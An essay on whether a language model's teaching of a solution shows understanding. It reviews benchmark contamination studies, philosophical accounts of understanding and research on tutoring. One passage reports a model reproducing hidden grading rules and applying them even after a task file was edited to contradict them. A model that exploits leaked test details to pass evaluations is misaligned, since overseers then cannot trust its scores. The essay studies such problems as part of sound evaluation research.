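# Teaching a Solution as Evidence of Understanding in Language Models

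## The question and the terms it uses

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question correctly because it understands the solution or because its training data contained something that matches the question. The answer often looks the same in both cases. One proposal for telling them apart is to have the model explain the solution or teach it to a learner, and to treat good teaching as evidence of understanding.

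In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave a school maths problem to ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, after a few solved examples that showed the format. The problem was this: Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, bakes four into muffins and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she make in a day? The model wrote that 16 − 3 − 4 leaves 9 eggs and that 9 eggs at $2 bring in $18, which is correct. It then wrote two more problems, each with a worked solution. The first was about the bolts of fibre in a robe, and the second was about a man called Josh who buys a house for $80,000 and repairs it. Neither problem was in the input. They are the two questions that follow Janet's, in the same order, in the published test the researchers had taken it from.

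The question is whether the model understood the duck problem. To understand a solution is to grasp why it works, which on most philosophical accounts brings the ability to use and adapt it in new cases. A pupil who sees why the eaten eggs are subtracted before multiplying by the price can also solve the problem when Janet keeps geese and sells their eggs by the dozen. Answer-matching is producing a correct answer from stored or superficial associations with the question, without grasping why it is correct. The model's answer of $18 is consistent with both understanding and answer-matching, but what it wrote next makes answer-matching hard to dismiss.

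### What a language model is and how developers train it

A language model takes in text and computes the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary comes next. Tokens are short words or pieces of longer ones. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A chatbot produces proofs and lessons in the same way as small talk. The calculation uses parameters, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base has 280 billion of them.

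Pre-training sets the parameters. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text and, at each position, compare its probabilities with the token that actually follows. They then shift the parameters slightly so that the actual token becomes more probable. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the quantity they try to make small is

−[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)],

where each term is the model's probability for the true next token given everything before it. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) puts the training text for this model at 33.5 trillion tokens. If a token is about three quarters of an English word, a person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need some 190,000 years to get through it.

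A model at this stage is a base model, and all it does is continue text. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base kept going after Janet's $18 because, in a document made of questions and answers, another question usually follows. It would have been ordinary for the model to invent the next question, but it reproduced the real ones in order, which is unusual.

Most models in public use have had further training. In fine-tuning, developers continue the same procedure on a smaller, chosen collection, often questions paired with the kind of reply they want. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts, a rule scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. For mathematics the rule can be simple. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the common version, which gives 1 if the final answer equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

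None of these procedures checks for understanding. The prediction error on the duck problem falls whether the parameters come to encode a method for such problems or just "$18" as the continuation of this wording. A reward for the final answer doesn't distinguish the two either. This does not show that models lack understanding. Training may well favour a general method when the problems are many and varied, because the method reduces the error on thousands of problems at once, while a stored answer helps with only one. But knowing how developers trained a model is not enough to determine whether it has a method or a stored answer for a given problem.

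### Benchmarks and contamination

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers. The problem about Janet's ducks comes from GSM8K, which *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) describes as grade-school word problems that need several steps of arithmetic, with 1,319 questions in the test set. Those questions stand in for all the other problems of the same kind, so a score is worth reporting only if success on them predicts success on the rest.

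Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, undermines that inference. It happens easily because developers collect most of their training text from the web, where benchmarks and their solutions also appear. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to giving the problems and solutions before an exam to students, who may not memorise the answers but will do better than students who never saw them. OpenAI had tested three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for contamination on this benchmark of software repairs. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original human-written fix or details of the problem statement word for word, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

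Qin and colleagues switched off the usual stopping rules so that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base kept generating text after each answer. They then compared the output with the test set, ignoring any question already in the input. They counted a GSM8K question as leaked only if the output contained its full text and the correct final answer. By that standard, 80.1% of the GSM8K test had leaked, compared with between 0.8% and 5.1% for three other recent base models. When they marked every leaked question wrong, the ERNIE model's score fell from 91.21 to 17.21.

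That fall does not show that the model was unable to solve the questions marked wrong, and the same figures give some reason to think it could. The questions that did not leak make up 19.9% of the test, and the model scored 17.21 of a possible 19.9 points on them. That is a success rate of about 86%, against about 92% on the leaked questions. The model may be able to solve most problems of this kind and also have stored many of them. Or the remaining fifth may have been in the training data too, and the probe failed to detect it. The score is consistent with both explanations, which is the practical reason for wanting another kind of evidence.

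*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much exposure to answers alone can raise a model's score. Each task was a small programming problem with four possible values to fill in. An arbitrary private assignment, which did not appear in the task, determined the correct value, so a model could not work it out. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the assignments for a different half of the tasks, so that every task had one version that had seen its answer and one that had not. The unexposed versions scored about 25%, which is chance. Exposure raised accuracy by between 3.22 and 10.66 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. These gains are modest, but they come purely from answer-matching. They persisted when Singh reworded the tasks (3.21 to 10.31 points), which shows that rephrasing a question is not enough to detect that a model has stored its answer.

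Changing the task sometimes does expose the stored material. Qin and colleagues cite a November 2026 report by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker on the Chinese model Kimi K3.1. In 23.3% of its attempts at a set of computing tasks, the model stated grading rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. When a task file was edited to contradict one of these rules, the model kept applying the old rule.

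### Stored working as well as stored answers

A teacher who suspects a pupil of copying an answer can ask to see the working. This helps less with a language model, because its training data may contain the working along with the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base output the robe and house problems with step-by-step solutions.

Wu and colleagues had found something similar in an older model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They gave it the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a newer set of problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none. In one example, they gave a related model, Qwen2.5-7B, only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It supplied the rest of the question, which asks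 when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and reached the correct answer, 7 (the number of divisors of 24 greater than 1), through coherent reasoning that alone would have given a reader no cause for suspicion.

Models are unlikely to produce such completions by lucky guessing. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, ran the same test on seven models with 60 recent competition problems, chosen because the models should not have seen them, and found no exact completions when the models received 60% of the text or less. With 80% of the text, the rate rose to 8.6%, mostly because so little remained to fill in. Failure to complete the text is much weaker evidence that a model has not seen a problem. Anand found almost no distinctive recall in two models that their developers had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math, the family in which Wu and colleagues had found so much. The fine-tuned models may have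 kept the benefit of the leaked problems and lost only the ability to recite them, though Anand does not claim to have proved this.

### An old remedy

The idea of judging understanding by the ability to teach, rather than by correct performance alone, is at least as old as Aristotle. Early in the *Metaphysics* he contrasts experience with mastery of a craft, which his translator W. D. Ross calls "art". A person of experience knows that a certain remedy helped Callias when he had a certain disease, and that it helped Socrates too. A person with the art judges that it helps everyone of a certain constitution who has that disease, and knows why. Aristotle grants that experience is no worse for practical purposes, and that experienced people succeed more often than those who have only theory. Success in treating patients therefore doesn't show who knows the cause, but he thinks the ability to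 teach does. He calls it "a sign of the man who knows" (981b) and says that people with only experience cannot teach.

The inference depends on Aristotle's view of teaching. A little further on, he writes that the people who instruct us are those who tell the causes of each thing. If so, someone who does not grasp the causes cannot instruct. Someone who had memorized another person's account of the causes would be an awkward case for him, and the passage does not address it.

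*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposes the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that examiners already used a version of the game with only one player being questioned. They used this oral examination, or viva voce, to find out whether a candidate really understood something or had "learnt it parrot fashion".

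He then imagined such an examination for a machine that had written a sonnet beginning with Shakespeare's line about a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it would not scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick would hardly mind being compared to Christmas. The machine answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas. Each question follows from the previous answer, so a prepared speech would soon stop helping the candidate. Turing wanted to rule out a crude alternative, a machine containing a recording of someone reading a sonnet and a switch to turn it on. He thought that if the answers stayed as good as these, Jefferson would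 no longer call the machine "an easy contrivance".

Aristotle calls teaching a sign of knowledge, not a definition of it, and locates knowledge itself in grasping the cause. Turing describes a way to discover whether someone understands but doesn't define understanding, and his paper opens by declining to define "think". Teaching and understanding can occur separately. An actor can deliver a physics lecture learned by heart without understanding it, and a fine mathematician may be unable to lecture. The more often teaching occurs without understanding, the weaker it is as evidence. An examiner in 1950 could assume that a candidate had memorised at most a textbook or two. A model trained on trillions of tokens has very probably processed many explanations of any given school topic, along with dialogues in which teachers answer pupils' questions about it.

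### Three ways to test a model by its teaching

In an explanation test, the model explains a concept or a solution, and a person or another language model grades the explanation. For the duck problem, the model might have to explain why one subtracts the eaten eggs before multiplying by the price. The grader may also ask follow-up questions, as in an oral exam.

In a tutoring test, the model has to respond to a pupil's work. Suppose a pupil forgot to account for the muffins and wrote that Janet makes $26. Graders score the model's response, for instance on whether it finds the mistake and whether it helps the pupil correct it without simply stating the answer.

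In a student-gain test, a student takes a test before and after receiving instruction from a model, and the model's score is the student's improvement. The test does not grade the instruction itself. The student may be a person, but in many experiments it is another language model, usually a weaker one. The model that gives the instruction is then called the teacher model, and the one that receives it the student model.

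## What it is to understand a solution

In a case the philosopher Duncan Pritchard introduced in 2010, a house burns down because of faulty wiring. A firefighter tells the owner the cause, and the owner tells his young son. The boy believes his father and can repeat the cause, but he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Pritchard holds that the boy knows the house burned down because of the wiring but doesn't understand why it burned down.

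The same distinctions apply to solutions. The first n odd numbers add up to n². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. A pupil who has looked up this formula in a reliable book knows that it is right. Suppose her classmate has heard from a teacher that it holds because each odd number is the difference between two consecutive squares. He knows why it is right, at least in the sense in which the boy knows why his house burned down, but he may not understand why.

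We can understand why the first n odd numbers add up to n² by picturing a square of dots with k dots along each side. Making the square one dot wider and one dot taller takes k dots for a new row, k for a new column and one for the corner, so (k + 1)² − k² = 2k + 1. Starting from a single dot, the square grows by 3 dots, then 5, then 7, so the first n odd numbers make a square with n dots along each side.

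A pupil who sees this can use the idea on other problems. The odd numbers from 7 to 19 turn a square of side 3 into a square of side 10, so they add up to 100 − 9 = 91. This is a weak test, because a pupil who knew only the formula could subtract the sum of the first three odd numbers from the sum of the first ten. A harder problem is to add up the numbers 1, 7, 19, 37 and so on. These are the gaps between neighbouring cubes (0, 1, 8, 27, 64), so the first n of them add up to n³. A pupil can work this out from the reason behind the formula for odd numbers, but not from the formula alone.

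Feeling that one understands is a poor guide to whether one does. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, describes someone who finds a refrigerator warm, sees that it is unplugged and thinks she understands why it stopped working. In fact it had short-circuited, and somebody then unplugged it for fear of fire. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reviews, argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. A pupil's sincere "I get it now" is therefore weak evidence of understanding, which is a reason to ask the pupil to demonstrate it instead.

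Most philosophers also require the explanation to be true, or nearly so. Someone who blames an arsonist for a fire that faulty wiring caused doesn't understand why the house burned down. It is less clear how close to the truth the explanation must be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives Catherine Elgin's example of a seven-year-old who believes that humans descended from apes. Strictly, humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape. Elgin thinks the child still has some grasp of evolution, and teachers who simplify for beginners rely on something like that being possible.

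### What someone who understands can do

Alison Hills (2016), in *Understanding Why*, describes what the boy lacks as a set of abilities, which she calls cognitive control. Write p for the fact to be understood and q for the reason it holds. Someone who understands why p believes that p and that q is why p, and in the right circumstances can do six things, which Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, quotes in full. For the odd numbers, p is the formula and q is the fact that each odd number is the gap between neighbouring squares. The abilities then come to this:

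1. Follow someone else's explanation of p. The solver can follow a teacher who draws the growing square.
2. Explain p in her own words.
3. Conclude p from q. Told only that the odd numbers are the gaps between squares, she works out that they add up to a square.
4. Conclude a similar fact from a similar reason. Told that 1, 7, 19 and 37 are the gaps between cubes, she works out that they add up to a cube.
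5. Given p, supply q.
6. Given a similar fact, supply the similar reason. Told that 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 is 4³, and that the pattern continues, she finds out why.

On this account, explaining is part of understanding, but the rest of teaching is not, since none of the listed abilities involves spotting a pupil's mistake or choosing an example the pupil can follow. Some of the abilities are also easier to fake than others. A solver with a good memory can supply q when asked about p, and may be able to give an explanation that only sounds like its own words. Drawing a conclusion about cubes is hard to fake unless the solver has memorised that case too.

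Many philosophers infer from such lists that understanding is a kind of know-how, more like being able to ride a bicycle than like knowing a fact. Sullivan (2017), in *Understanding*, accepts that the abilities are part of understanding but rejects the inference. She retells the fire story with old nine-volt batteries as the cause. The father, who once put his tongue to such a battery and felt the jolt, sees how the fire started and how he could have prevented it, but his daughter does not. Sullivan grants this difference but argues that ordinary knowledge already involves abilities. A driver who sees that a traffic light is red knows it because he would also have got the colour right if it had been green, while someone who guesses correctly doesn't know. This ability to form true beliefs reliably is unlike a potter's ability to centre clay on a wheel. Sullivan argues that the abilities on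 Hills's list are like the driver's, so they give no reason to think that understanding is more than knowledge of facts.

Morita replies with an example from chemistry. Alice reads in a textbook that ammonia molecules are polar (one end carries slightly more charge than the other) because of their pyramid shape. She has good grounds for trusting the book, so she knows that the shape causes the polarity. But she may still be unable to work out that water molecules are polar too when told that they are bent. She used her ability to judge a source, whereas understanding would require the ability to work out polarity from shape.

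The pupil whose teacher told him about gaps between squares is in Alice's position. He was right to trust his teacher, but that doesn't help him with the cubes. I think Morita is right that using an ability to acquire a fact differs from gaining an ability by understanding the fact. Sullivan's narrower claim can still be true, because working out the sum of the gaps between cubes is more like judging evidence than like shaping clay, and Morita allows that the two abilities may be of the same kind.

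Other philosophers explain the difference between father and child by how much each of them knows. In *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, Khalifa takes knowledge of a good and correct explanation as the standard for understanding, and holds that understanding comes in degrees. Students who have learned a correct explanation by rote understand a little. They understand more as they learn further details and better explanations, and as they learn to rule out rival ones. The pupil who can only repeat the sentence about gaps therefore understands a little. He understands more when he learns why the gap is always 2k + 1, and when he can reject the idea that any evenly spaced numbers add up to a square (2 + 4 is 6, which is not a square).

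Khalifa holds that explaining is the usual effect of understanding, and that putting an explanation into words can add to that understanding. He says that students who protest that a grade doesn't reflect how deeply they understand are often unconvincing, because understanding is not so easily separated from expressing it. Sullivan ties explaining more closely to understanding, since she counts constructing explanations among the abilities that make up understanding. Neither account treats helping a learner as part of understanding.

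If understanding is knowledge, it may also matter how the solver came by the explanation. Grimm describes a blacksmith who heats his anvil until the chestnuts on it burst, and who touches each one with his hammer just as it bursts, so that the hammer seems to break it. One day he forgets to heat the anvil, and the hammer does shatter the chestnut. A passer-by who concludes that the hammer broke it is right, but on any other day she would have drawn the same conclusion and been wrong. Grimm thinks she doesn't understand why the chestnut broke. Jonathan Kvanvig thinks someone can understand despite this sort of luck. For example, a reader who happens to pick the one accurate history of the Comanches from a shelf of bad ones can still understand why they dominated the southern plains. If Grimm is right, a correct explanation isn't always enough to tell whether the speaker understands, because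 it doesn't show how the speaker arrived at it.

### What someone who understands has in mind

Hills's list does not explain what makes the abilities possible. In 2013 Daniel Wilkenfeld proposed that they come from a mental representation that the person could alter in small ways to draw useful conclusions. The growing square of dots is a good candidate for such a representation. A solver can change it to a cube that grows by adding a layer to three of its faces, and then find the difference between consecutive cube numbers.

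Wilkenfeld gives a more exact account in *Understanding as Compression*. In a given context, one person understands a thing better than another does to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from an accurate and shorter description. For example, someone can store a long string of alternating 0s and 1s by remembering only that it alternates and starts with 0. Wilkenfeld measures compression by minimum description length, which adds the length of a general hypothesis about the data to the length of the data when described using that hypothesis. A smaller total means better compression.

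Wilkenfeld contrasts himself with a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire logic proof so that he could write it out quickly in an exam. If the student had forgotten one step, even a trivial one, he would have been lost. Wilkenfeld instead remembers the proof's general structure, the rules of the system and some methods, and he rebuilds the rest when he needs it.

For the odd numbers, the account requires the solver to rebuild the proof from something as small as "each odd number is the border that makes the square one larger". But n² also compresses the list 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on very well, and a pupil can use it without any idea why it works. Wilkenfeld answers this with the phrase "of the useful kind". The context determines which kind of information counts, and when the question is why the formula holds, the useful kind is proofs and their variations, not more sums. This answer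 is reasonable, but it means a tester has to decide what the solver should be able to generate before measuring how well she compresses it.

On this view, someone who understands a solution can usually teach it, though the definition doesn't require a listener. Wilkenfeld observes that a mathematician who wrote out the same proof three times would be unlikely to use exactly the same words, and someone who rebuilds an explanation each time can normally fit it to a listener. The definition also suggests that removing a step and seeing whether the solver can restore it would test understanding more thoroughly than asking for a polished lesson.

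In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) starts from the view that understanding why something happens means grasping a correct explanation of it, and asks what grasping is. One of his examples is a physics student who has learned by rote which forces act on a block sliding down a slope. The student draws the arrows correctly, believes the explanation and is justified in believing it. But when the objects are arranged in an unfamiliar way, the student leaves out or misplaces the force with which a surface pushes back. Strevens concludes that the student has the belief and the knowledge but lacks the ability to recognise such forces when they occur.

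For Strevens, grasping a property means being able to recognise its instances. A person grasps it better the more accurately they recognise instances and the more varied the cases they can handle. The ability must be their own, so recognising fossils from their museum labels doesn't count. Being able to recite a definition adds nothing if the person can't apply it. Grasping a whole explanation means recognising its parts and how they fit together, though Strevens develops the idea mainly for simple properties.

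For the odd numbers, Strevens's account requires the solver to recognise odd numbers, squares and the gaps between squares, including in unfamiliar cases. She should be able to tell that 37 is such a gap (19² − 18²) and that 38 is not. She must also recognise the relation between them, in which each sum is the previous square plus its border. A test based on this account would have her identify which new arrangements of dots grow in this way.

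Teaching is only loosely connected to grasp in this sense. Strevens describes a child who is good at arithmetic and has just learned what a prime number is. She can check whether a number is prime but can do almost nothing else with the idea, yet he says she grasps it firmly. Using an idea and explaining it are separate in principle, but they are more closely connected in science, because nobody can recognise an electric charge without beliefs about what charges do, and the same beliefs can be used for explaining. Strevens also regards grasp as only a first step towards full understanding, so he can agree that the child has much left to understand about primes.

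### Understanding without an explanation

Aristotle thought that people who know the cause can teach and people with only experience cannot. In *Understanding Without Explanation* (2009), Peter Lipton argues that an explanation has to be explicit, but the knowledge of causes it provides can come in other ways, so someone who knows a cause may be unable to explain it. One of his examples is a person who watches an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, and comes to see why planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. Another is a scientist expert at running a complicated machine, who has a sense of what affects what in it that she can't put into words.

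Lipton's argument rests on separating an explanation from its benefits. He lists four benefits: knowledge of causes, of what must be so, of what could have been so, and of how different things fit together. On his view, understanding is having these benefits, however one got them. For instance, Galileo assumed for the sake of argument that heavier bodies fall faster, and imagined tying a light body to a heavy one. The light body should slow the heavy one down, yet the pair is heavier than the heavy body alone and so should fall faster. The contradiction shows that the speed of fall cannot depend on weight. Lipton holds that this gives understanding because it shows that the result is necessary, although it doesn't directly explain why bodies fall as they do.

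The odd numbers give an example of each case. A child who builds squares out of tiles may come to expect that each border will need two more tiles than the last, and may use this to fill any square floor, without being able to say anything about odd numbers. An older pupil may follow a proof by contradiction, like Galileo's, that the first n odd numbers add up to n². Suppose the formula fails, and let n be the smallest number for which it does. This n cannot be 1, so the formula holds for n − 1, and adding the nth odd number gives (n − 1)² + (2n − 1) = n². The formula therefore holds for n, which is a contradiction. The pupil can now be certain that the formula always holds, but may still not have noticed that each odd number is the border that turns one square into the next.

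On Lipton's account, a solver would need only one of the benefits to understand a solution, so teaching is loosely tied to understanding. The child with the tiles might show another child what to do but could still fail every test that asks for an explanation.

Khalifa gives the strongest reply, partly because he concedes so much. He accepts that the people in Lipton's examples understand something, but argues that for every such case there is a correct and reasonably good explanation that would give all of the same understanding and more. For example, one person might learn from the orrery in silence, while another can do everything the first can and also give a running commentary. The second person knows which words describe which causes, and Khalifa counts that as a gain in understanding. If someone objects that words add nothing, he answers that explanations do not need speech. A man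 who signs "flipping the switch starts the motor" has explained something, and perhaps so has a man who flips the switch to show an audience what it does.

Similarly, Galileo's argument refutes one potential explanation of falling, but someone who knew the real cause could also rule that explanation out. *Understanding Necessarily and Understanding Actually* (Wilkenfeld, 2023) examines how understanding why something must be so relates to understanding why it actually is so. The two are harder to separate in mathematics, since a true theorem could not have been false. Even there, being certain of the formula differs from seeing what makes it true.

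Lipton's examples show that a solver who teaches badly may still understand the solution, and Khalifa grants this. His reply supports only the weaker conclusion that a solver who can also explain the solution understands more than an otherwise identical solver who can't.

### Whether a language model can understand

All these accounts describe people. Wilkenfeld writes that understanding "seems to be a cognitive state of persons", and Hills requires the person who understands to have beliefs. Some philosophers and linguists think that language models like today's could not understand anything, however well they performed.

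The best-known argument for this is John Searle's Chinese Room, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). A man who reads only English sits in a room with an English rule book for handling Chinese characters by their shapes. People outside send in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and sends back characters that, unknown to him, are excellent answers. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

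Wilkenfeld likens his fellow student to a logician in the Chinese Room, but the student would have got stuck at the first step he forgot, so a good examiner could have caught him. Searle stipulates that the man in the room never gets stuck. That man could teach the odd-number formula in Chinese, answer the pupils' questions and go on to cubes. If Searle is right, no performance can show that a program understands, so good teaching is no better evidence than a correct answer.

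The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the room. If anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rules and records, just as a person understands English although no single brain cell does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, and would still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that the system he was running in his head might understand Chinese even if he didn't. The argument then depends on an intuition about a man who carries out billions of steps from memory, and intuitions about such a man are probably unreliable.

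Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, base their argument on how models learn rather than on what programs are. They define meaning as the relation between the form of an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn that relation. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts to answer in place of one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking, that she has only some sticks, and asks what to do, the octopus cannot help because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

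This was a poor forecast of what models would be unable to say, since current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller can reply that the advice comes from text by people who did know what bears are. Their claim was also limited to training on form alone, and left open what a system might learn from text combined with images or other information about the world. In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed people working on language technology and found them evenly split, with 51% agreeing that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense.

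The octopus is also better placed to understand odd numbers than bears. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, and that models can learn such relations from text. The argument is most plausible for mathematics. Nobody has ever seen the number 37, and what there is to know about it consists of relations that text can state completely, such as that it is odd, prime and the difference between 18² and 19². Strevens's account leads to a similar result, because a program limited to text cannot pick out a dog in the street but can pick out primes and differences between squares without anyone's help.

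Wilkenfeld's account gives reasons both for and against saying that a language model can understand a solution. He says that a computer might encode a proof using a pattern in its symbols that no person would use, and that this would not be understanding. He considers the tie between understanding and how people process information an advantage of his view. But he also thinks the concept of understanding probably refers to a state that could be realised in more than one way. On that second view, a model should be judged by how much information it can generate from how little.

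Pre-training reduces a model's prediction error, which is, apart from the choice of unit, the length of the training text when encoded with the model's help. This is one of the two lengths in Wilkenfeld's measure. The other is the length of the hypothesis, here the model itself, which the pre-training objective does not directly include. A large model can store many answers alongside any general methods, so low prediction error does not establish the kind of compression Wilkenfeld means.

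Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use research on what happens inside models to distinguish three levels of understanding. At the lowest level, a model has an internal feature that connects the different ways one thing can appear. At the next, it connects such features into facts about the world and keeps track of changes. At the highest, it stops relying on memorised facts and computes them with a single compact mechanism. This level is close to what Wilkenfeld means by compression, and it would separate a model that understands the sum of odd numbers from one that has stored the formula. Beckmann and Queloz do not conclude that models understand as people do, because a model may run several mechanisms for the same task side by side, some general and some superficial.

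Others argue from behaviour. Kristian González Barman, de Regt and colleagues (2024) propose testing scientific understanding in people and machines with the same tasks, because they take understanding to be the ability to perform those tasks. In *Going Whole Hog*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) go much further. They start from the observation that chatbots answer questions and make suggestions. They argue that answering a question implies knowing something, that knowing implies believing, and, by similar steps, that these systems have understanding, beliefs and intentions in the full sense.

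The first step is the weak point. When ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote "$18" for the duck problem, it may have been answering a question or continuing a test it had memorized. Describing the output as an answer, in the sense that implies knowledge, assumes that the model was answering the question.

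## Reciting, explaining and teaching

Calling a text "teaching" can assume too much. The word covers tasks of very different difficulty, and a speaker can do the easiest without knowing what the words mean. Carter and Nickel (2014), in *On Testimony and Transmission*, describe a man called Rupert who has lost his voice and can't get his laptop online. He writes down questions for his eight-year-old son, Ian, to ask the internet provider by phone. Ian repeats the instructions he hears, and Rupert fixes the connection. The instructions are accurate and useful, but Ian understands none of them.

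Reciting is repeating a stored account of a solution, as Ian did. It requires remembering the account and recognizing that it fits the question. Explaining is selecting the parts of what one knows about the solution that answer a particular why-question. Teaching usually includes explaining, but a teacher also finds out what the learner believes, chooses the next step based on that, and checks whether it worked.

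### A pupil adds a half and a third

Pupils often add fractions by adding the tops and then adding the bottoms, as in 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. In *What are the common mistakes when adding fractions?*, NFER, an English educational research body, reports that only 54% of pupils correctly added 2/3 and 1/6 to get 5/6. A common wrong answer was 3/9.

A tutor who recites tells a pupil adding 1/2 and 1/3 to find the lowest common denominator, which is 6, rewrite the fractions as 3/6 and 2/6, and add the numerators to get 5/6. This is correct, but the tutor would have said the same if the pupil had written a different answer, such as 1/5, or no answer.

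Suppose the pupil asks why adding the tops and bottoms doesn't work. A tutor who explains might answer that halves and thirds are pieces of different sizes, so counting them together is like adding a pound coin to a penny and calling the total two. Cutting the half into three and the third into two makes every piece a sixth, and there are five of them. Other questions about the same sum need other answers. If the pupil asks whether twelfths would work, the tutor can say yes, because 6/12 + 4/12 = 10/12, which equals 5/6, and the lowest common denominator only keeps the numbers small. If the pupil asks how anyone could have spotted the mistake, the tutor can point out that 2/5 is less than 1/2, and adding a third to a half can't make it smaller.

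These explanations could come from memory, just as the recited rule could, since schoolbooks and websites are full of them. Lesson-matching, named by analogy with answer-matching, is producing a good explanation from stored explanations of the same kind without understanding it.

A tutor who teaches would first ask how the pupil got 2/5, because there is more than one way to get it. Braithwaite and Siegler, in *A Cognitive Model of Fraction Arithmetic*, built a computer model of how people do such sums. They found that overgeneralising a procedure and repairing one that has broken down could account for most of the errors observed. This pupil may have carried over the rule for multiplying fractions, which treats tops and bottoms separately. Or the pupil may have begun to look for a common denominator, got stuck and improvised. The pupil may also have drawn one bar in two parts and another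 in three, shaded one part of each, and counted two shaded parts out of five. That method would correctly give the fraction of penalties scored by a footballer who scores one out of two and then one out of three.

The best next step depends on which of these happened. Pointing out that 2/5 is less than 1/2 may help the pupil who misapplied a rule. The pupil who is thinking of penalties won't see a problem, because the footballer's scoring rate did fall. That pupil needs to see that the two bars are separate wholes, while the sum is about parts of a single whole. The tutor also can't assume that a pupil expects a sum to be larger than its parts. *Do children understand fraction addition?* reports experiments in which children in the fourth to eighth grades estimated sums of fractions. About half of their estimates were smaller than the same child's estimate of one of the fractions being added.

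Checking whether the lesson worked also takes some thought. Suppose the pupil now gets 5/6 for 1/2 + 1/3, and correctly answers 9/20 when the tutor sets 1/4 + 1/5 as a test. The pupil may only have noticed that 5 is 2 + 3 and 6 is 2 × 3, and may now be adding the bottoms to get the new top and multiplying them to get the new bottom. This works whenever both tops are 1, since 1/a + 1/b = (a + b)/ab, but on 2/3 + 1/6 it gives 9/18, or 1/2, instead of 5/6. A tutor who understands the solution can work out why the shortcut succeeds and set a sum on which it fails.

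A tutor could also do some of this from memory. NFER describes the mistake of adding the tops and bottoms of fractions and suggests cutting up a sheet of paper and adding the parts as a remedy, so a tutor could have stored the two together. Even the shortcut may be in print somewhere. These pairs become less useful as the conversation goes on and the right reply depends on several things the pupil has said. A stored reply is unlikely to suit a pupil who began with penalties, was persuaded by the cut-up paper and then found the shortcut. The difference is one of degree, though, and a tutor with enough stored replies could handle many such conversations.

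### Tutors who tell and tutors who build

Human tutors often recite even when they could do more. In *Understanding Tutor Learning*, Roscoe and Chi (2007) reviewed research on peer tutors, students assigned to teach other students, to find out why they learn only modestly from tutoring. By their rough estimate, tutors end up 0.35 standard deviations ahead of students who didn't tutor.

Roscoe and Chi distinguish knowledge-telling from knowledge-building. In knowledge-telling, tutors state what they already know, with little elaboration or checking of their own understanding. In knowledge-building, they check whether they understand, connect ideas, draw new inferences and correct their own errors as they teach. Roscoe and Chi found that tutors of all ages mostly engaged in knowledge-telling, and that those who did more knowledge-building tended to learn more.

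Only six of the reviewed studies measured both what tutors did and what they learned, while another twelve recorded only behaviour. In one of the twelve, fifth and sixth graders with minimal training tutored classmates in mathematics. Demonstrating steps or directing the pupil made up 69% of the tutors' actions, and building on what the pupil had said or got wrong made up 16%. In another, conceptual explanations made up just 5.7% of middle-school tutors' actions. Training helped, but the improvement did not always last. Seventh graders who had learned to ask each other probing questions in a set order gave better explanations and scored higher on tests, yet many tutors in that study went back to telling once the researchers took away their prompt cards.

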